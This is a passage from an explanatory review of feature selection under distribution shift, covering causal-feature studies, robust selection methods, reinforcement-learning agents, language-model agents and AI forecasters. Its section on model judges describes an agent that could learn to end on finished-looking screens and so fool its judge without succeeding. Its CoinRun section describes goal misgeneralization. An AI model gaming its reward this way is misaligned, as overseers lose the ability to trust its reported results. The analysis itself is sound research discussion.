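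The coloured digits were a favourable case, with two training settings and one unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, for linear problems, the method finds the best stable predictor only if there are more settings than unstable features, so with 50 unstable features it would need data from at least 51 hospitals.

Unstable features can look stable when combined, because their changes can cancel. Suppose one feature differs between sick and healthy patients by 3 units on average in the first hospital and by 1 unit in the second, and another differs by 1 and then 3. Each is visibly unstable, but their sum differs by 4 in both hospitals, so it looks stable, although nothing keeps that difference at 4 in a third hospital. A predictor that also uses such a sum has a lower training error than one restricted to truly stable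 features, so the method selects it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor built only from unstable features can also be selected if those features are predictive enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues get a worse result for nonlinear networks. They construct a network that ignores the unstable features on nearly all training cases but relies on them for cases that look different. Its penalty is tiny, and telling it apart from the ideal network could take exponentially many cases. In a sufficiently different setting it behaves like an ordinary network, and if the unstable links reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves that a network can score well on the objective and still fail in a new setting, although training won't necessarily find such a network. Several later variants of the method have the same weaknesses.

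### Sixteen tasks in which using only causes did not help

Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran the largest direct test of causal features in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, work, education, benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift. They tested every model in the settings it was trained on and in one held back from training.

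They sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. "Anti-causal" features are effects of the outcome.

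For diabetes, the four causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features also included obesity, diet and exercise, which were not classed as causal because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were among the six anti-causal features, because diabetes makes them more likely. The causal group was usually small, with eight of 54 features for voting and five of 7,491 for deaths in hospital.

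Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features were the most accurate, both in the familiar settings and in the new one. Models trained on the arguably causal features came second, and those trained on the causal features came last. These rankings hold "up to error bars", so some of the differences are too small to be sure of.

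Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in new settings either. In seven tasks, the shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones. Causal features had the smaller gap only for predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the familiar settings, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new setting. Yet adding them to the causal features surprisingly improved accuracy in the new setting for all five tasks.

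Eight tasks had enough training settings for invariant risk minimisation and similar specialised methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

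The hand sorting must contain mistakes, so the researchers also tried leaving out one causal feature at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal group, and drawing 500 random feature sets for each task. Almost none of these sets beat using all features. The exception was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, the task with the largest shift gap in TableShift. Some smaller sets did better in the new setting there, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

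The causal sets were also much smaller, so the comparison mixes the effect of selecting causes with the effect of using fewer features. In seven tasks, the models that used the causal sets mostly predicted the more common outcome, which suggests that those sets contained too little information. The arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison because they were usually closer in size to the full set. Their shift gaps were indistinguishable from those of all features in 15 of 16 tasks. These results are good evidence that restricting a model to causes gave no extra protection against shift in these tables, but weaker evidence on whether causes are any less stable than other features.

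### Why the extra features helped

The result is compatible with the theory, which concerns the worst case under changes of any size. In the lung example, the rule with the breath test is better until Var(u) rises sixfold, and the changes between American states or groups of patients may well be milder. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did better only under a strong shift.

Ordinary models are even harder to beat when they are trained on several settings. Ordinary regression on equal numbers of cases from the clinics with Var(u) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 4 gives 0.68X₁ + 0.32X₂. Its error is 0.49 in the first clinic and 0.87 in the second, so it beats smoking alone in both, and it would also do so in new clinics with Var(u) below 5.25. Pooling moves weight away from the test because the test is sometimes poor, and nobody has to decide which feature is the cause.

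The theory also assumes that the features include every cause, which is rarely true of a census table. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome. When these exist, a feature that isn't a cause can still help prediction by standing in for one that wasn't recorded.

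For example, suppose that air pollution H also damages the lungs, so that Y = X₁ + H + e, and that nobody records it. The table does include complaints about smog, Z = H + v. Let H have a variance of 1 and v a variance of 0.25. Complaints don't harm anyone's lungs, so a strict causal selection would leave them out. Now use the model in a city where H is higher by 2 on average:

| Rule | Error in the benchmark | Error in the new city |
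|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| X₁ + 0.8Z | 1.20 | 1.36 |

The rule restricted to the recorded cause is much less stable than the rule that adds a non-cause.

Reddy and colleagues report signs of hidden confounding in real tables, although the role of an unmeasured variable is hard to confirm. Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation: if the settings contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier for one setting is also the best for the others. That amounts to covariate shift, which can't be the whole explanation because Liu and colleagues traced most large losses in census and traffic tables to concept shift. Concept shift can arise when causes are missing from the data, as with English proficiency in Puerto Rico.

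Later results are similar. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged up to 75 and tested them on older ones. A model restricted to variables that an algorithm had identified as causes predicted well, but one that also used the other variables did even better.

Small models are not automatically more durable either. In 2023 Joshua Lemmon and colleagues trained models on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on patients from 2017–2019. The full models had become significantly worse at predicting long stays and sepsis. The lasso and a method that removes features and retrains kept only about 4% to 13% of the features, and the resulting models did about as well as the full ones in both periods, so they were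 no more robust. Causal selection gave mixed results. But when the researchers retrained the small models on the later patients with the old feature lists, they generally matched models trained on those patients with every feature, so the old lists were still good enough and mainly the weights needed updating.

### Choosing features for the worst plausible setting

If the weights can be updated later, the choice of features becomes a different problem. A hospital group designing a questionnaire has to decide now which questions to ask, and each clinic can fit its own model to the answers afterwards. Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, choose the k features for which the worst-off population does as well as possible:

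min over sets S of k features, max over populations i, of the error of the best model for population i that uses only S.

In the lung example, suppose we can select only one feature, Var(X₁) = 1, and each clinic fits its own weights. The breath test has an error of 0.22 in the clinic with the good machine and 1.33 in the other. Smoking has an error of 1.00 in both. The breath test has a lower average error (0.78), but smoking has a lower worst-case error.

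Checking every set of features is impossible when there are hundreds, so Swaroop and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice about each feature with an adjustable amount of random noise. They first fit a model to each population using all the features. They then add noise to each feature and adjust the amounts to keep predictions good in the population where they are worst, while a penalty pushes the noise up. Features that can take a lot of noise are dispensable. The method adds noise instead of shrinking a feature's values because a model could undo the shrinking with a larger weight.

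Testing across settings covers only populations already in the data. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) considers a manufacturer that must choose which sensors to build into a product before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer will later fit a lasso to their own conditions. The paper represents those conditions by reweighting the benchmark cases. Each case starts with a weight of 1, which can change to any value between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where δ is below 1 and the total weight stays the same.

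The lasso excludes a feature whose weighted association with the prediction errors is below a threshold. Hanada and colleagues calculate a single upper limit on that association for all permitted weightings. If the limit is below the threshold, the lasso will not select the feature under any permitted weighting, so the manufacturer can leave the sensor out.

The method never eliminates a feature that some permitted customer's lasso would use, though it may keep some that nobody needs. It assumes linear models and pure covariate shift, which means the link between features and outcome can't change, so it offers no protection against features like blood-culture orders. Since δ is below 1, it also assumes that no kind of case can double its share and no new kind can appear.

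In *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026) score a set of features by its average error across settings plus a multiple of the variance of those errors. Lower scores are better, so the variance term penalizes sets whose error changes between settings. To search the enormous number of possible sets, they collect candidates from other selection methods and train a diffusion model on them, a type of network also used to generate images by gradually removing noise. The model learns which features tend to appear together, and the search uses both the model and the score. They report better accuracy under shift than the lasso-type, tree-based and stability-selection methods they compared it with.

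However, the score can miss a reversal in a feature's link to the outcome, because it comes from a separate small predictor trained in each setting. If a high breath-test result meant damaged lungs in one clinic and healthy lungs in another, each clinic's predictor could learn its own direction. The errors would be equal, and the feature would look perfectly stable. The method also guides its search with scores based on invariant causal prediction, which may catch such a case. Swaroop and colleagues' criterion also ignores reversals, but this does no harm in their setting because each population will have its own model.

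### When to drop an unstable feature

The choice is seldom only between trusting an unstable feature fully and dropping it. In the lung example, a rule that gives the test a weight of w and smoking a weight of 1 − w has an error of (1 − w)² + w² Var(u). The table compares four weights as the machine gets worse:

| Weight on the test | Var(u) = 0.25 | Var(u) = 1.5 | Var(u) = 4 | Var(u) = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
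| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 5.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the highest possible Var(u) is 4, giving the test a weight of 0.2 minimizes the worst-case error. That weight also beats dropping the test whenever Var(u) is below 9. Dropping the test is the safest choice only if nobody can put an upper limit on Var(u).

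Someone who cares about the average result should use the expected value of Var(u). If there is a one-in-three chance of the bad machine, with Var(u) = 4, and the machine is otherwise as good as in the benchmark, the expected variance is 1.5. Keeping the full weight of 0.8 is then exactly as good as dropping the test. A weight of 0.4 is much better than either, with an expected error of 0.60.

Even a feature with a small weight can make predictions worse if its link to the outcome reverses. If new software coded the test results in the opposite direction, the rule with a weight of 0.2 would have an error of 1.61 (again with Var(X₁) = 1), which is worse than ignoring the test. So a feature whose direction could flip, or whose values could become arbitrarily wrong, should be removed unless someone would notice in time. A feature should also be removed if its link to the outcome depends on events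 that won't yet have happened when the prediction is needed, such as a blood-culture order.

A feature that is merely likely to become less accurate is usually worth keeping at a reduced weight. The case for keeping it is stronger if it may be a proxy for an unrecorded cause, or if deployment outcomes will arrive soon enough to refit the weights. Even with the bad machine, the best rule, 0.8X₁ + 0.2X₂, still uses the test and has an error of 0.80, compared with 1.00 for smoking alone.

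The number of labelled deployment cases needed depends on the size of the change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a learner with plenty of benchmark data, a list of candidate feature sets that might be stable, and n labelled deployment cases. They prove that no algorithm can reliably benefit from the best candidate unless that candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about log(number of candidates)/n. Large shifts create large differences between the candidates, so knowledge of causes is most useful after a large shift. To guard against making predictions worse, their procedure discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from those of a model trained on the deployment cases alone.

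In the lung example with normally distributed errors, if Var(u) has risen to 4, about 25 labelled cases are usually enough to show that the benchmark rule has become worse than smoking alone. If Var(u) has risen only to 2, the benchmark rule's error is 1.32 and the error from smoking alone is 1.00, and showing the difference takes about 200 cases.

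## How agents that act can find out which observations matter

The tests described so far use recorded data. An agent that acts can also experiment by varying its actions and observing which of its inputs change.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward as feedback. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on observations, to raise the total reward over an episode, such as one level of a game. Each observation may contain hundreds of inputs, or features. The agent must infer which actions were right and which features mattered solely from rewards that may come long after the actions that led to them. Training usually takes place in a simulator, which then serves as the benchmark.

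### A reward that fits two goals

An agent can't learn from rewards which of two inputs matters if both always point to the same action. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

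The coin and the wall are like two features that agree in every benchmark case. Going to the coin and going to the wall earn the same reward on every training level, so the agent can't learn which one matters from more training on such levels.

A little variety in where the coin appears during training can help. The failure became rarer as Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent could then collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

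Without such variety, the agent may not register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin, so a coin in an unusual place would not have looked unfamiliar.

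*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train on the test levels, where it received no reward information. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the wall are no longer together, but not which of the two earns the reward, so the preference for the coin must come from assumptions in the algorithm.

Rare exceptions in training may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training that stops slightly short of the best possible policy. Suppose the total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of the training levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop with that agent.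 The same agent may lose almost all of the reward if the coin is away from the wall in every deployment level.

Their remedy is to train for the worst level instead of the average one. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains to minimize the highest regret. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is away from the wall, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the agent goes for the coin. Once the worst-case regret is within 0.01 of its minimum, the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible for any mix of levels in the pool. In simulated mazes, agents trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained in the ordinary way, though they still failed in some cases.

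The guarantee requires a correct reward on every level, and it covers only levels in the pool. If nobody thinks to build levels with the coin elsewhere, the adversary can't choose them.

### Randomising actions to find the inputs that respond

Distractors create a similar problem on a larger scale. A robot may have a hundred sensor readings that have nothing to do with its task, and some of them will rise and fall with its movements or its rewards. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, separate these from the rest with a randomised experiment before training begins. Their procedure, Interventional Boundary Discovery, has six steps:

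1. Record 80 baseline runs of 200 steps each, in which a simple program varies the actions in waves and reacts weakly to the observations.
2. Record another 80 runs from the same starting conditions, but with every action chosen at random.
3. For each input in each run, calculate the average distance it moves in 1, 5 and 10 steps. The longer intervals can catch delayed effects.
4. Compare the baseline runs with the random ones, using a separate t-test for each interval. Multiply the smallest of the three p-values by 3 (a Bonferroni correction).
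5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across all the inputs, with a 5% limit on the expected share of false discoveries.
6. Keep a mask, a list that marks each input as "use" or "hide", and train the agent on the inputs that passed.

The experiment takes 32,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the training that follows.

The actions have to be random because a distractor can share a hidden cause with the agent's ordinary actions. Suppose that an unstable power supply disturbs a robot's motors and also a nearby meter, which has no effect on anything. Let C be the disturbance and

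action = C + e₁, arm = action + e₂, meter = C + e₃,

where C has variance 1, e₁ and e₃ have variance 0.1, e₂ has variance 2, and all four are independent. The meter then has a correlation of 0.91 with the action, compared with 0.60 for the arm, so a filter that looks for inputs related to the actions would prefer the meter. If the robot draws its actions at random, C no longer affects them. The meter's correlation with the action drops to zero, while the arm's stays at 0.60 if the random actions vary as much as the old ones. In the procedure's own terms, the meter moves no differently in the random runs than in the baseline runs, so it fails the test.

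Liu, Cheng and Bogdan tested this case by adding 12 distractors with such a hidden cause to three simulated robots. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of selected inputs that were correct with the share of correct inputs that were selected. A filter based on the statistical dependence between inputs and actions scored 0.92 when the hidden cause affected neither the actions nor the distractors, and 0.40 when it affected both. The randomised procedure scored 0.93 in the first condition and 0.95 in the second.

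The next table shows how well agents performed after training. The "oracle" is an agent that receives exactly the original inputs and no distractors. Each number is the average total reward per episode over five training runs:

| Task and number of original inputs | Distractors | All inputs | Dependence filter | Randomised procedure | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk (24) | 6 | 857 | 705 | 854 | 785 |
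| walker_walk (24) | 50 | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| walker_walk (24) | 100 | 414 | 87 | 842 | 785 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 6 | 508 | 161 | 429 | 472 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 50 | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 100 | 63 | 33 | 436 | 472 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 6 | 748 | 197 | 939 | 925 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 50 | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 100 | 8 | 13 | 907 | 925 |

With 100 distractors on cheetah_run, an agent with all the inputs scored 63, compared with 436 with the procedure and 472 for the oracle. The dependence filter usually did worse than no selection, even though the researchers specified how many inputs it should keep.

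Hiding inputs did not always help. On walker_walk with 50 distractors, the agent with all inputs earned 902 and the one with the mask earned 792. The oracle earned only 785, so mistakes in the mask can't explain the difference. The difference may be luck, since it is only about twice its standard error. Still, the score of 902 shows that a network can learn to ignore 50 distractors when it also has 24 useful inputs.

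A stronger passive method predicts each action from the observations before and after it, and keeps the inputs that help most with the prediction. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, it kept two distractors and four of the six useful inputs, and the agent scored 28. The researchers blame the two distractors, but leaving out two useful inputs may have hurt the score as much.

### Influence and relevance are different things

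The procedure tests whether an agent can influence an input, but some inputs matter even though the agent can't influence them. A driver needs to see a traffic light but can't change it, so the procedure would hide the light. The experiments could not expose this weakness, because Liu, Cheng and Bogdan treated all the original inputs as responsive to actions and added only distractors that were not.

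An agent can also influence inputs that don't matter, so a test of influence could easily keep them. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested exploration methods with a "noisy TV", a distractor whose random content depends on the agent's actions. Many exploration methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar or unpredictable situations, which random content always supplies. In their grid-world tasks, most such methods dropped to almost no successes. The two that kept succeeding gave a bonus only where several models trained on the same experience disagreed, and the models stop disagreeing once they have all learned that the content is random.

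More narrowly, the procedure relies on random actions, which are harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous on a road or a hospital ward. It also measures how much an input moves, so it can miss an input whose average level shifts while its movements stay the same size. On reacher_hard, it found none of six such inputs until the researchers added a test of average levels.

A sensible precaution is to check whether any hidden input improves predictions of the reward and to restore those that do, which would include the traffic light.

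### Grouping observations by rewards and consequences

*Bisimulation* builds the reward into the definition of what matters. It sorts observations into groups, and two observations may share a group only if, for every action,

- they give the same distribution of immediate rewards, and
- they have the same probability of leading to each group at the next step.

Giving every observation its own group always satisfies this, so the useful grouping is the one that satisfies it with the fewest groups. An agent that knows only the current group can do as well as one that sees everything.

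Suppose a traffic light is red or green with equal probability at each step, and the leaves on a nearby tree point left or right. Driving earns 1 on green and −1 on red, and waiting earns 0. The four possible observations fall into two groups, red and green, because the leaves affect neither the reward nor the next light. An agent that knows the group drives only on green and earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that can't see the light can't average more than 0. The randomised procedure would hide both the light and the leaves.

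Bisimulation would not have prevented the CoinRun agents' failure, though, because on their training levels, grouping states by the position of the wall and disregarding the coin is enough to predict every reward correctly.

Sorting camera images into exact groups is impractical because two images are almost never identical. Many methods therefore learn a *metric*, a distance between observations x and y of roughly the form

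d(x, y) = |difference in reward| + γ × (distance between what follows x and what follows y),

where γ is below 1 and gives later differences less weight. A network then learns to compress each observation so that distances between the compressed versions match d. Two images of the same road with different leaves should end up in the same place.

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the metric is responsible for these methods' performance. They compared five metric methods with two simpler ones on 370 combinations of simulated control task and noise. Metric methods usually include extras such as self-prediction, in which the network predicts its own next compressed observation, and normalisation, which keeps the compressed values on a common scale. A simpler method, DeepMDP, uses self-prediction and reward prediction but no metric. When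 the researchers added normalisation to DeepMDP, its average reward on one walking-robot task rose from 348 to 776, compared with 761 for the best metric method in its original form.

They also trained separate networks on the metric alone. These networks filtered out some noise, but less than networks trained on self-prediction. Adding the metric to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. The grey background videos that earlier papers had used as distractors were hardly more difficult than a plain background, so good results with them were weak evidence of robustness.

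This counts against the metrics as computed in practice more than against bisimulation itself. Reward prediction and self-prediction correspond to the two conditions in its definition. The metric methods approximate bisimulation less directly, using distances that depend on the agent's current policy, rewards from older policies and an imperfect model of what comes next.

A newer method drops the metric and works with the two conditions. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train a network to compress everything observed so far into a state sₜ, and maximise the expected value of

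Σₜ [ log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log q(sₜ | full history) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ],

where aₜ is the action, rₜ is the reward and p is the agent's model. The last term improves when the state predicts the reward well. The first two compare the model, which sees only the previous state and action, with an adversary q that sees the full history. With the best possible adversary, their difference is at most zero on average, and it reaches zero only when the previous state has kept everything that helps to predict the next one.

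This formula doesn't penalise a state that also keeps the leaves. The pressure to drop them comes from a limit on how much the state can hold, which the paper's theory doesn't cover.

The method averaged 701 on six control tasks with background videos, changing colours and a moving camera. The best earlier method averaged 599, and DreamerV3, a well-known method that learns to reconstruct whole images, averaged 277. The agents had not seen the test videos before. Without the adversary, the method averaged 606, so reward prediction and the capacity limit seem to account for much of its performance, in line with the 2025 results.

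In Reacher-easy, one of the six tasks, an arm has to reach a target that appears in a random place and, like the traffic light, doesn't respond to actions. The new method scored 930, while the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suspect that many earlier methods capture too little about the target because they concentrate on what the agent can move.

An agent can sometimes do well without discarding the background. In two robot-arm tasks in front of photographed rooms, DreamerV3 had slightly higher average scores than the new method, although the differences were not significant. DreamerV3 needed about three times as many parameters, and its internal states for similar-looking rooms clustered together far more than the new method's did. The new method's states are also specific to one reward, so if the task changes, the agent may need information it has learned to ignore.

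### Language-model agents and feedback they can check

Language-model agents read instructions, files and error messages, and nobody can use a t-test to screen every sentence for relevance. But many of their tasks have results that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests or a proof that must compile. The agent can try something, see whether the result improves, and work out which information mattered.

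ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures this kind of learning on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can run their own tests as often as they like, and they can submit work to a judge that checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. Averaged over all tasks, the scores closely followed the curve

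S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there and β sets the steepness. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after 12.

A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, since the best of several random attempts also tends to rise as attempts are added. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six two-hour runs that each started from scratch, on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, so accumulated experience added about 7 points beyond the gain from repeated attempts.

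Detailed feedback helps an agent find what to work on. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data, and the judge scored each part separately. The motion of the two colliding objects scored lowest, so the agent concentrated on estimating their masses, and the score for that part rose from 64 to 89 within an hour. A single total score would have made the weakness harder to find. Even so, only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score.

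Weaker agents more often relied too much on their own local tests, which can differ from the judge's evaluation just as a benchmark can differ from deployment. The same judge supplies the feedback and the final score, so the results show how well an agent learns one task but give little evidence of how much it could use elsewhere.

### Learning the wrong lesson from noisy experience

Some agents write down rules after each task and reuse them later, without any change to the underlying model. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, built RSE-Bench to test what happens when the experience behind those rules is noisy. They added four kinds of noise, one at a time:

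- irrelevant or misleading remarks in the instructions,
- outdated, irrelevant or near-duplicate material among the evidence,
- gaps in the record of what the agent did, with about a quarter of the text missing,
- outcomes attached to the record of a different attempt.

The correct evidence was always available, and the scoring did not change. After the learning phase, the researchers froze the rules and tested the agents on new tasks.

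Across three learning methods, two models and six sets of tasks, learning from clean experience raised the average score from 66.3 to 71.1. The agents kept 42% of that gain when the instructions were noisy, about 35% when records had gaps or mismatched outcomes, and 25.5% when the evidence was noisy. Bad records did this damage even though the agents had carried out those tasks under clean conditions and only the account of what happened was wrong. Storing each outcome with the right attempt is probably one of the easiest improvements for anyone who runs such agents.

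For one method on spreadsheet tasks, Yu and colleagues also varied the noise in the test. The percentages show how well the agent did:

| Experience it learned from | Clean test | Noisy instructions in the test | Noisy evidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Clean | 90.0 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Noisy instructions | 74.6 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Noisy evidence | 74.2 | not tested | 70.0 |

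Rules learned from clean experience added 10 points on the clean test, but when the test was noisy, the agent did worse with them than without any rules. Training under the conditions expected in deployment, which is the usual advice, lowered the score from 77.5 to 71.3 with noisy instructions and from 78.8 to 70.0 with noisy evidence.

The smaller differences may be chance, since an agent with no rules scored 3 to 4 points higher with clutter, which is unlikely to have helped it. The results also come from one method, one model and one type of task. A likely mechanism is that the agent turns a detail of one messy case into a general rule and leaves out the condition under which the rule holds. In one example, an agent that had learned from noisy experience misread rows that were already filled in and overwrote the formula for the total.

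With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the largest loss from noisy learning on the spreadsheet tasks was 6.3 points, compared with 15.8 for the model in the table.

### When the reward itself is unreliable

Many computer tasks have no simple check for success, so researchers use another model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave a vision-language model the instruction and the final screenshot. The model's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, was the agent's reward.

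Such a judge makes two kinds of error. Let f be the share of failures that it accepts and m the share of successes that it misses. The average verdict is f for failed attempts and 1 − m for successful ones. The researchers correct for this by using

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m),

which averages 0 for failures and 1 for successes. If f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, a positive verdict is worth 1.14 and a negative one −0.29. Estimating f and m requires a set of attempts with known outcomes, and the researchers kept a third of their own tasks aside for this.

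Training separate agents for macOS, Windows and Linux raised the average success rate from 23.3% to 30.8% with the raw verdicts and to 35.9% with the corrected ones. The reason for the extra gain isn't clear, because within one operating system the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so on average it can't change which policy is best. The correction may have made training steadier, or part of the difference may be luck, which can't be ruled out because the paper gives no error bars.

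The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same whatever the agent does, but training can push the agent towards cases where the judge is easiest to fool. With the same f and m, an honest policy that succeeds half the time gets an average verdict of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. Another policy never succeeds but always ends on a screen that looks finished, which the judge accepts 60% of the time. This second policy earns a higher raw reward than the honest one (0.60 against 0.55) and a higher corrected reward (0.57 against 0.50).

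A finished-looking screen is an unstable feature for the judge to rely on, because it correlates with success in ordinary attempts but stops doing so once an agent is trained to produce it. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may change as the agent improves. Someone who trains on such a judge should therefore keep scoring a sample of recent attempts by hand, and stop trusting the reward if the share of attempts the judge passes rises while the hand-scored success rate does not.

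## How forecasters choose evidence about future events

People who forecast elections or wars have to pick a few items out of a lot of news and decide how much weight to give each. The outcome that would show whether they chose well comes only once, often months later, and they can't rerun the event with different actions, as an agent in a simulator can.

### How people learn to weigh imperfect evidence

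Psychologists study this skill with large numbers of similar cases and quick answers. In a classic experiment, Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower's *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (1988), participants saw a long series of invented patients with up to four symptoms. They guessed which of two diseases each patient had, then learned the right answer. One disease was three times as common as the other, and no symptom was conclusive:

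| Symptom | Share of rare-disease patients with it | Share of common-disease patients with it | Chance of the rare disease, given the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 10% |

If the symptoms are independent given the disease, the best rule is to diagnose the rare disease when symptom 1 is present and symptom 4 is absent. That rule is right about 81% of the time, compared with 75% for always diagnosing the common disease. Even the best rule is therefore wrong in about one case in five, and a learner who changes rules whenever feedback shows an error will never settle on it.

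Participants substantially overestimated how strongly symptom 1 pointed to the rare disease. Gluck and Bower explained this with a simple learning rule. After each case, the learner changes the weight of every symptom that was present by

r × (outcome − prediction),

where r is the learning rate. With a high r the weights chase noise, and with a low r they improve slowly. Symptom 1 often appears together with symptoms that point to the common disease, so its weight has to grow large enough to offset theirs. It then misleads anyone who considers it alone.

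J. David Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, gave some people feedback immediately and others only after each block of trials. Those given delayed feedback could still learn a rule based on one feature, but they did not learn categories that required them to combine two.

Real forecasters wait much longer than that, and no two of their cases are alike. Some are still consistently good, and those with the best records in forecasting tournaments are called *superforecasters*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

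### The steps inside an AI forecaster

A language model's own knowledge stops at some date, so an AI forecaster needs a way to fetch recent evidence. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a typical sequence of steps, and each step can lose something useful or let in something harmful:

1. The model writes five search queries about the question. Evidence that no query asks for is lost here, and an ambiguous name can bring in news about something else.
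2. The program retrieves the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries, from the 60 days before the forecast. This excludes older articles that could show how often such events happen. In tests on past events, a wrong date can let in an article that reveals the outcome.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the program keeps up to ten that score at least 4. An article about an unlikely plan can pass because it is on topic, while a dull but informative statistic fails.
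4. The model summarises the articles in bullet points, which can drop a date or turn "may" into "will".
5. The model reasons through the question five separate times and gives five probabilities.
6. The program takes the median. This removes wild answers, but also the answer of a single run that noticed something the others missed.

The first four steps select the evidence and the last two weigh it. None of them involves checking whether a given kind of article has predicted outcomes before. The relevance filter selects articles only by their meaning, like the language models that selected features by their names.

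*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that changes several of these steps. Its search is "agentic", meaning the model sees the results of one query before it writes the next. Ten agents work separately, then a supervisor model looks for points where they disagree and searches again to settle them. If the supervisor isn't highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses the plain average of the agents' forecasts.

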